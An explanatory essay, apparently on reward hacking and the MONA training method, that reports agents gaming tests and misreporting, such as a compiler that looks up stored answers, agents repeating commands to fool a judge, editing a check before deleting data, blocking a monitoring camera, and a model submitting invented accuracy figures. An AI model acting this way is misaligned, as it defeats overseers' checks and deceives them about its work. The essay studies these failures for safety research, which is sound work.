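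The most blatant case was a C compiler. One agent computed the correct outputs for the visible test programs in advance and stored them in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table, and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that chose between versions kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

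Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but the gaps grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of results exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, partly because some long programs divide easily into separate parts. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and models released since may do better still.

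Not all of this is reward hacking. Combinations of features are harder to get right than single features, so an honest but unfinished program will usually have a gap too. The real compiler had a gap of 10 points. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that didn't work together. A gap of 0 doesn't always mean the program works, since a program that fails every test also has a gap of 0.

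Letting the agent see tests of combined features, the obvious remedy, cut the gap from 35 points to 9 for the SQL database, although that task had only 11 hidden tests. The gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and hardly changed for several other tasks. Better tests help mainly when the agent is able to build the whole system but has had no incentive to do so.

An earlier version of the study, in an appendix to Zhao and colleagues' paper, shows more directly that improving a part can fail to improve the whole. Agents had to speed up small pieces of code that run on graphics processors. In 73.8% of cases, the piece ran faster on its own, but training a complete model with it was no faster or failed.

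These agents revised their code and kept the versions that scored well on the tests, but none of them was trained on the scores with reinforcement learning. The results therefore show what selection by separate scores can do within one project, but not how an agent would behave after training on such scores.

### Commands that imitate good work

For evidence from training, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, a paper from October, combined rewards at three levels for agents that repair software and work in a terminal. The agent first writes a plan, and a program divides its run into the stages of that plan. Each stage has conditions that should hold when it ends, written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The rewards are:

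- **Outcome:** +1 if the run succeeds and −1 if it fails.
- **Stage:** a bonus if the stage met its conditions, or an equal penalty if it didn't. This is 0.5 in successful runs and 0.2 in failed ones.
- **Tool call:** a penalty for useless commands, such as repeating the same command, which brings the step's reward down to −1 or lower. Useful commands earn nothing extra.

Code checks some of the stage conditions, but a language model has to judge the rest, and the agents learned to mislead it. For example, if a condition requires the agent to keep fixing and retesting its work, the agent could appear to meet it by running the same test several times without fixing anything.

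Wang and colleagues measured this by training a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without the penalty for useless commands. Without it, the model repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training. It solved 49.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repairs, compared with 56.0% with the penalty. It also used 18.7% more tool calls. With the penalty, repeated commands almost disappeared.

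The formal language didn't prevent the cheating, because the weak point was the judgment of whether a condition held. The penalty worked against patterns that Wang and colleagues had listed in advance, but an agent could still find others, such as running slightly different but equally useless tests.

### The case against rewarding only outcomes

Removing process rewards altogether also creates problems. An outcome reward penalizes the good steps in a failed run, as GRPO did with the backup. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *CAPO* that when a solution reaches the right answer through a faulty step, GRPO also rewards that step as much as the sound ones.

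In one run by Cheng and colleagues, which also gave process scores double the usual weight, the program that checked answers began to accept long, repetitive solutions because their final answers were correct. Within five training steps, the model had learned to repeat itself and its accuracy had collapsed. The program checked only final answers, and the process reward model did not detect the repetition because its training data contained nothing similar.

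Xie and colleagues keep the outcome as the main reward and use step scores only to correct it. A general-purpose language model reads each solution and lists the wrong steps. If the answer is right, tokens in sound steps earn 2 and tokens in wrong steps earn 1, so any solution with a correct answer scores higher than any solution with a wrong one. Models with 1 to 7 billion parameters did better with this method than with training on answers alone. But when the penalty for wrong steps was too large, the models wrote long solutions full of simple, correct steps, and fewer of their answers were right. Penalizing mistakes can also encourage padding, because trivial steps are unlikely to contain mistakes.

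Wang and colleagues compared their three-level reward with GRPO on outcomes alone. In software repair, the outcome-only model improved for about 15 steps but was back near its starting level by step 20, while the model trained with the three-level reward kept improving through step 30. They use the stage rewards only when every attempt at a task fails or at least 75% succeed, because outcome rewards provide little training signal when nearly all attempts have the same result. Stage rewards can capture progress on a task before the model succeeds at it. In the longer training of a 27-billion-parameter model, the model failed one task at the first three checkpoints, but the share of stages that met their conditions rose from 2 of 8 to 4 of 7 and then 5 of 6, before it succeeded at the fourth checkpoint.

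The evidence against process rewards is strongest for one design, a plain sum of learned scores, on mathematics problems and with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The evidence for them comes mostly from similar problems and models, with process scores that are bounded, measure progress or only adjust an outcome reward. Wang and colleagues' comparison extends it to software, but with a single 9-billion-parameter model and short training runs. (None of this settles whether step rewards can prevent reward hacking that takes several steps to carry out, which is a separate argument for them.)

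In all these experiments, the researchers could check the final result, even when they didn't train on it. Cheng and colleagues noticed the empty answers at step 270 because their program still recorded how many answers were correct. The process scores were rising at the time, so the same failure would have looked like progress on a task where nobody can check the result.

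## Should an agent learn from later outcomes or from a judge's forecast of them?

Suppose the database agent can edit the script that checks for a backup, and its reward depends on the script's output. The agent earns 0 for changing the script to always report a backup, then +10 for deleting the table. Its total is 10, compared with 9 for making a real backup first, and the data is gone.

The edit alone earns 0 and a deletion with the original script earns −20, so the agent needs both steps to get a positive reward. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking. They define it as an unwanted strategy that gets a high return and has at least two steps that are each necessary for that return but not sufficient on their own. In single-step reward hacking, one unwanted action gets a high reward, as when a chatbot pleases a user by agreeing with a false belief.

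Multi-step hacks are usually harder to catch because there are far more sequences of actions than single actions, and an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one. Developers normally deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, which fails if nobody notices. Scoring each step doesn't solve the problem if the agent still maximises the sum of the scores, because a score of 0 for the edit doesn't cancel the +10 that follows.

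### Training each step on a forecast

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to choose the action that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\big]$$

A MONA agent learns to choose the action that maximises

$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model. The training program cuts each recorded run into single steps, so rewards from later steps never count towards earlier actions. It then adds the approval to each step's reward and applies a standard learning algorithm.

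In the database example, an overseer gives a real backup an approval of +10 if they expect the agent to delete the table afterwards. The overseer sees no use in editing the check, so they give the edit 0.

| First action | Immediate reward | Best total if later rewards count | Approval | Immediate reward plus approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the check | 0 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Back up | −1 | +9 | +10 | +9 |
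| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete at once | −20 | −20 | 0 | −20 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the edit, while MONA favours the backup. MONA works here as long as the overseer sees no reason to approve of the edit, even if the overseer doesn't recognise it as a trick. Under MONA, an agent that understood the trick perfectly would still get no reward for taking the first step.

If a designer used the same forecast as a potential, with 10 for the state with a backup and 0 for the others, the totals would still be 10 for the hack and 9 for the honest job, because potentials cancel over a run. Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal behavior unchanged, even when that behavior is a hack. MONA can change what is optimal because it does not add up rewards across steps.

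The forecast therefore has to reflect what the overseer wants, not the reward the function will give. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the best return available from the next state, a MONA agent is optimal for the original reward. When the check is corruptible, that return is +10 after the edit, so the agent would learn the hack from this approval. They also prove that if the approval equals the return an expert would get from the next state, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it picks the best action at each step instead of copying the expert's.

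### What the agent has a reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about causal diagrams. In these diagrams, arrows run from an action to the state it produces, from that state to later states, and from each state to its reward. An agent has a "control incentive" over something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a number its training maximises.

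In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can have a control incentive over every later state and reward. With MONA, only the current reward and approval count, so the agent has a control incentive over the immediate reward, the approval and the state its action directly produces, but not over any later state or reward.

The agent still has a reason under the theorem to influence the overseer's approval, for example by making a bad action look promising. The theorem also covers only incentives, so an agent can still hack the reward by accident. Suppose the overseer approves of the edit because it makes the script simpler. Deleting the table then has an immediate reward of +10, so a MONA agent will do it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it much less dangerous than training that searches for such combinations.

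MONA's protection also depends on the size of each step. If the agent can edit the check and delete the table with one command, the hack becomes a single step, and MONA offers no protection. The MONA paper recommends making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

### Writing tests that are easy to pass

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for a problem, which another model scored for whether they were valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote a program, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length.

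The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer", which left room for improvement. They trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using ten random seeds for each. Both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also counted the reward for the program towards the writing of the tests.

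After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it switched to programs that always returned the same value. These programs passed the agent's own tests but did badly on the researchers' separate ones. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on the separate tests, and its program for the sorting problem correctly sorted the list.

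The overseer's score gave the MONA agent no reason to write varied tests, since ten copies of one correct test would have scored just as well. The agent probably kept writing varied tests because the model did so before training and nothing discouraged it. The researchers confirmed that the agent also tried the hack during training, so its better behaviour wasn't just due to never finding it.

Under MONA, the agent could still game this task in a simpler way, by writing a program in the second step that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

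In another two-step experiment, on simulated loan applications, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to use information it was supposed to ignore, even with a monitor in place, while a model trained with MONA did not. An experiment with two agents bidding in auctions was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to produce collusion, but the agents tried colluding and then went back to competing.

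### A camera that the agent can block

The longest runs took place in a much simpler setting, a four-by-four grid where an agent has 50 steps to push boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in. There are two boxes, and each adds 1 to the reward. The designers want the agent to deliver only one, but it can block the camera with a box and then push both into the hole. Each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward, so the second box makes up for 100 extra steps, twice the length of a run.

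Farquhar and colleagues used an exact planning algorithm that let them set the horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count. They calculated the approval from the value function of an agent that delivers only one box. The agent behaved as intended with a horizon of one step, which is MONA, but blocked the camera more often with longer horizons.

They then added random noise to the approval. The one-step agent failed more often, and the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which the agent did the task reliably without hacking. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

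A designer with a poor forecast might therefore try to compensate with a slightly longer horizon. The safe length depends on how complicated the hack is. When the researchers changed the task so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. In a real task, nobody knows how many steps the shortest hack takes.

A further test replaced the planning algorithm with a neural network and started training from an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA trained the agent out of this behaviour about as quickly as it taught a new agent to do the task. A short horizon can therefore remove a hack the agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

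### When the forecast uses outcomes

The protection against reward hacking disappears if the approval is based on what happens next. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish each run in simulation and used the result as the approval for the agent's first step. Reward hacking returned because the agent learned to influence the frozen model's decision.

They list six ways to set the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. The table applies them to the edited check.

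| How the overseer sets the approval | When the edit gets approval |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the job themselves | If the edit would help them |
| Predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | If they can see a use for the edit |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | If the predictor foresees a high reward, whatever the reason |
| Finishes the job themselves in a simulator | If the false report leads them to delete the table |
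| Lets the agent finish the job in a simulator | If the trick works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the real job | If the trick works |

The prediction market is risky because traders who notice the edit can profit by correctly betting on a high reward, without mentioning that it comes from a hack. The bottom row amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Several methods from earlier sections also belong in the lower half of the table. Setlur and colleagues reward a step by letting another model finish the solution and counting how often it succeeds. That is reasonable when a program compares the answer with a known one, but it would reward a hack if the agent could tamper with the comparison. Liang and colleagues show raters simulated consequences. This method has the same weakness, but it helps against misleading single replies, which MONA cannot prevent.

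### What forecasts miss

When the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, top players at first thought it was a blunder, but after the game they understood that it was brilliant. AlphaGo could learn such moves because its training rewarded wins. A human judge scoring each move would have discouraged this one, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to produce with MONA.

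Judges can also be wrong about ordinary actions. Suppose the overseer thinks backups are almost useless and gives them an approval of 0.5. Backing up then scores −0.5, so the agent immediately stops doing it. An agent that learns from outcomes would learn that backups are worthwhile after a few runs in which it backed up and then deleted the table. A MONA agent would learn nothing about the backup from any number of these runs, because the +10 counts only towards the deletion. With potential-based shaping, an equally bad forecast would only delay learning.

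The overseer also has to predict whether the agent will delete the table after a backup, and that forecast goes out of date as training changes the agent.

Outcomes are the better guide when the agent cannot affect how people measure them. In Go, for example, the rules determine who won, whatever the players do. When the agent can affect the measurement, it can exploit any flaw in it, and a more capable agent does so more effectively. Errors in a judge's forecast are less dangerous because the agent can gain from them only one step at a time.

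In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of that time. They thought people could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, so they recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the designer doesn't trust the monitor to find them all. Using a weak monitor's verdicts as a training signal can teach an agent to evade the monitor. They compared this to breeding resistant bacteria with weak antibiotics.

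### The dispute over myopic training

Training agents on approval is an older idea than MONA. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents, which take the action that an overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. He argued that such agents fail more gracefully than agents that pursue a goal. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent behaves carelessly and somebody soon notices, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem.

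The drawback is that an action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the less capable of the two limits how well the agent can act. Christiano hoped to raise this limit gradually by improving the overseer along with the agent.

The ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. In one of his examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. To prevent this, the overseer would have to rate crossing a bridge that will collapse far below 0.

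Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training has major drawbacks and that nobody had shown a clear safety benefit. AlphaGo's designers only needed a rule for who had won in order to train it. If they had needed to approve of each move, they would first have had to understand Go better than the program did, which he thought would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

He also pointed out that myopic training needn't produce short-sighted thinking. An agent trained on a far-sighted overseer's approval benefits from planning ahead, since that helps it work out which actions will get approval. In fact, for any function $M(s,a)$ that scores single actions, there is an ordinary reward that makes the same actions optimal over the long run:

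$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

In the database example, let $M$ be the immediate reward plus approval. Backing up has $M = 9$ and the best action afterwards has $M = 10$, so the equivalent reward for backing up is 9 − 10 = −1, as in the original task. Editing the check has $M = 0$ and the deletion after it has $M = 10$, so the equivalent reward for the edit is 0 − 10 = −10. The other rewards don't change. Ordinary reinforcement learning would therefore behave as well as MONA if the designer added a penalty of 10 for editing the check.

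But the designer has to think of the hack to write that penalty. Approval has the same effect when the overseer sees no use in the edit. Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, made a related reply to Ngo at the time. He agreed that myopic training doesn't imply short-sighted thinking, but argued that small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval are unlikely to.

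Ngo doubted that approval would protect overseers from manipulation, either. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include some propaganda for AI. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If they imagine it in detail, the propaganda may sway them into approving the opening. Imagining it only roughly would avoid this, but an overseer who did the same for a rocket couldn't supervise its construction, because judging an early step can require foreseeing which bolts the rocket will need months later.

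The test-writing experiment is some evidence against this dilemma. The overseer's score trained a competent agent but was too crude to teach it the hack. However, many of the problems needed only a line or two of code, so the task required very little foresight. The experiment doesn't answer Ngo's objection, which concerns projects whose early steps are hard to judge.

Ngo preferred to train mostly on outcomes and add some approval. He also considered a compromise in which the overseer waits until the end of a run to approve or disapprove of each action. This makes the overseer's job easier, but it belongs in the bottom row of the table because the overseer would approve every step that led to a successful hack.

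### Tests since 2025

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the camera task to test approval supplied by a trained model. The baseline for agents with neural networks came from the original project's released data. In that data, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Agents trained using MONA with exact approval never hacked the reward and behaved as intended in 99.9% of runs.

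Heath then trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The classifiers also needed examples of hacking to learn from, and an overseer who cannot recognise a hack could not provide them.

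Current agents do hack on longer tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of agent software and language model on 20 programming projects with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. An audit that relied partly on a language model found that the agent tried to exploit the environment or the tests in 13.8% of the 1,300 runs.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks that required a series of tool calls and found exploits in 0% to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model. In one run, a model read the program that checked submissions, saw that it never loaded the trained classifier, and submitted invented accuracy figures and an empty file. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained mainly through reinforcement learning, had the highest rate at 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for another model built on the same base model. The two also differ in other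 parts of their training, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

Thaman also found that simple changes to the environment, such as removing access to the grader's files, cut exploits by 88% without lowering the success rate. This is a reason to try protecting the outcome measure before giving up on learning from outcomes, at least when the designer can find the shortcuts.

Both benchmarks measured agents that had already been trained, and neither trained any with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues' language-model experiments had only two steps, and Heath used only the grid, so none of these tests covers long runs with current agents. It is unknown how much hacking MONA would prevent in such runs, or how much useful ability agents would lose.
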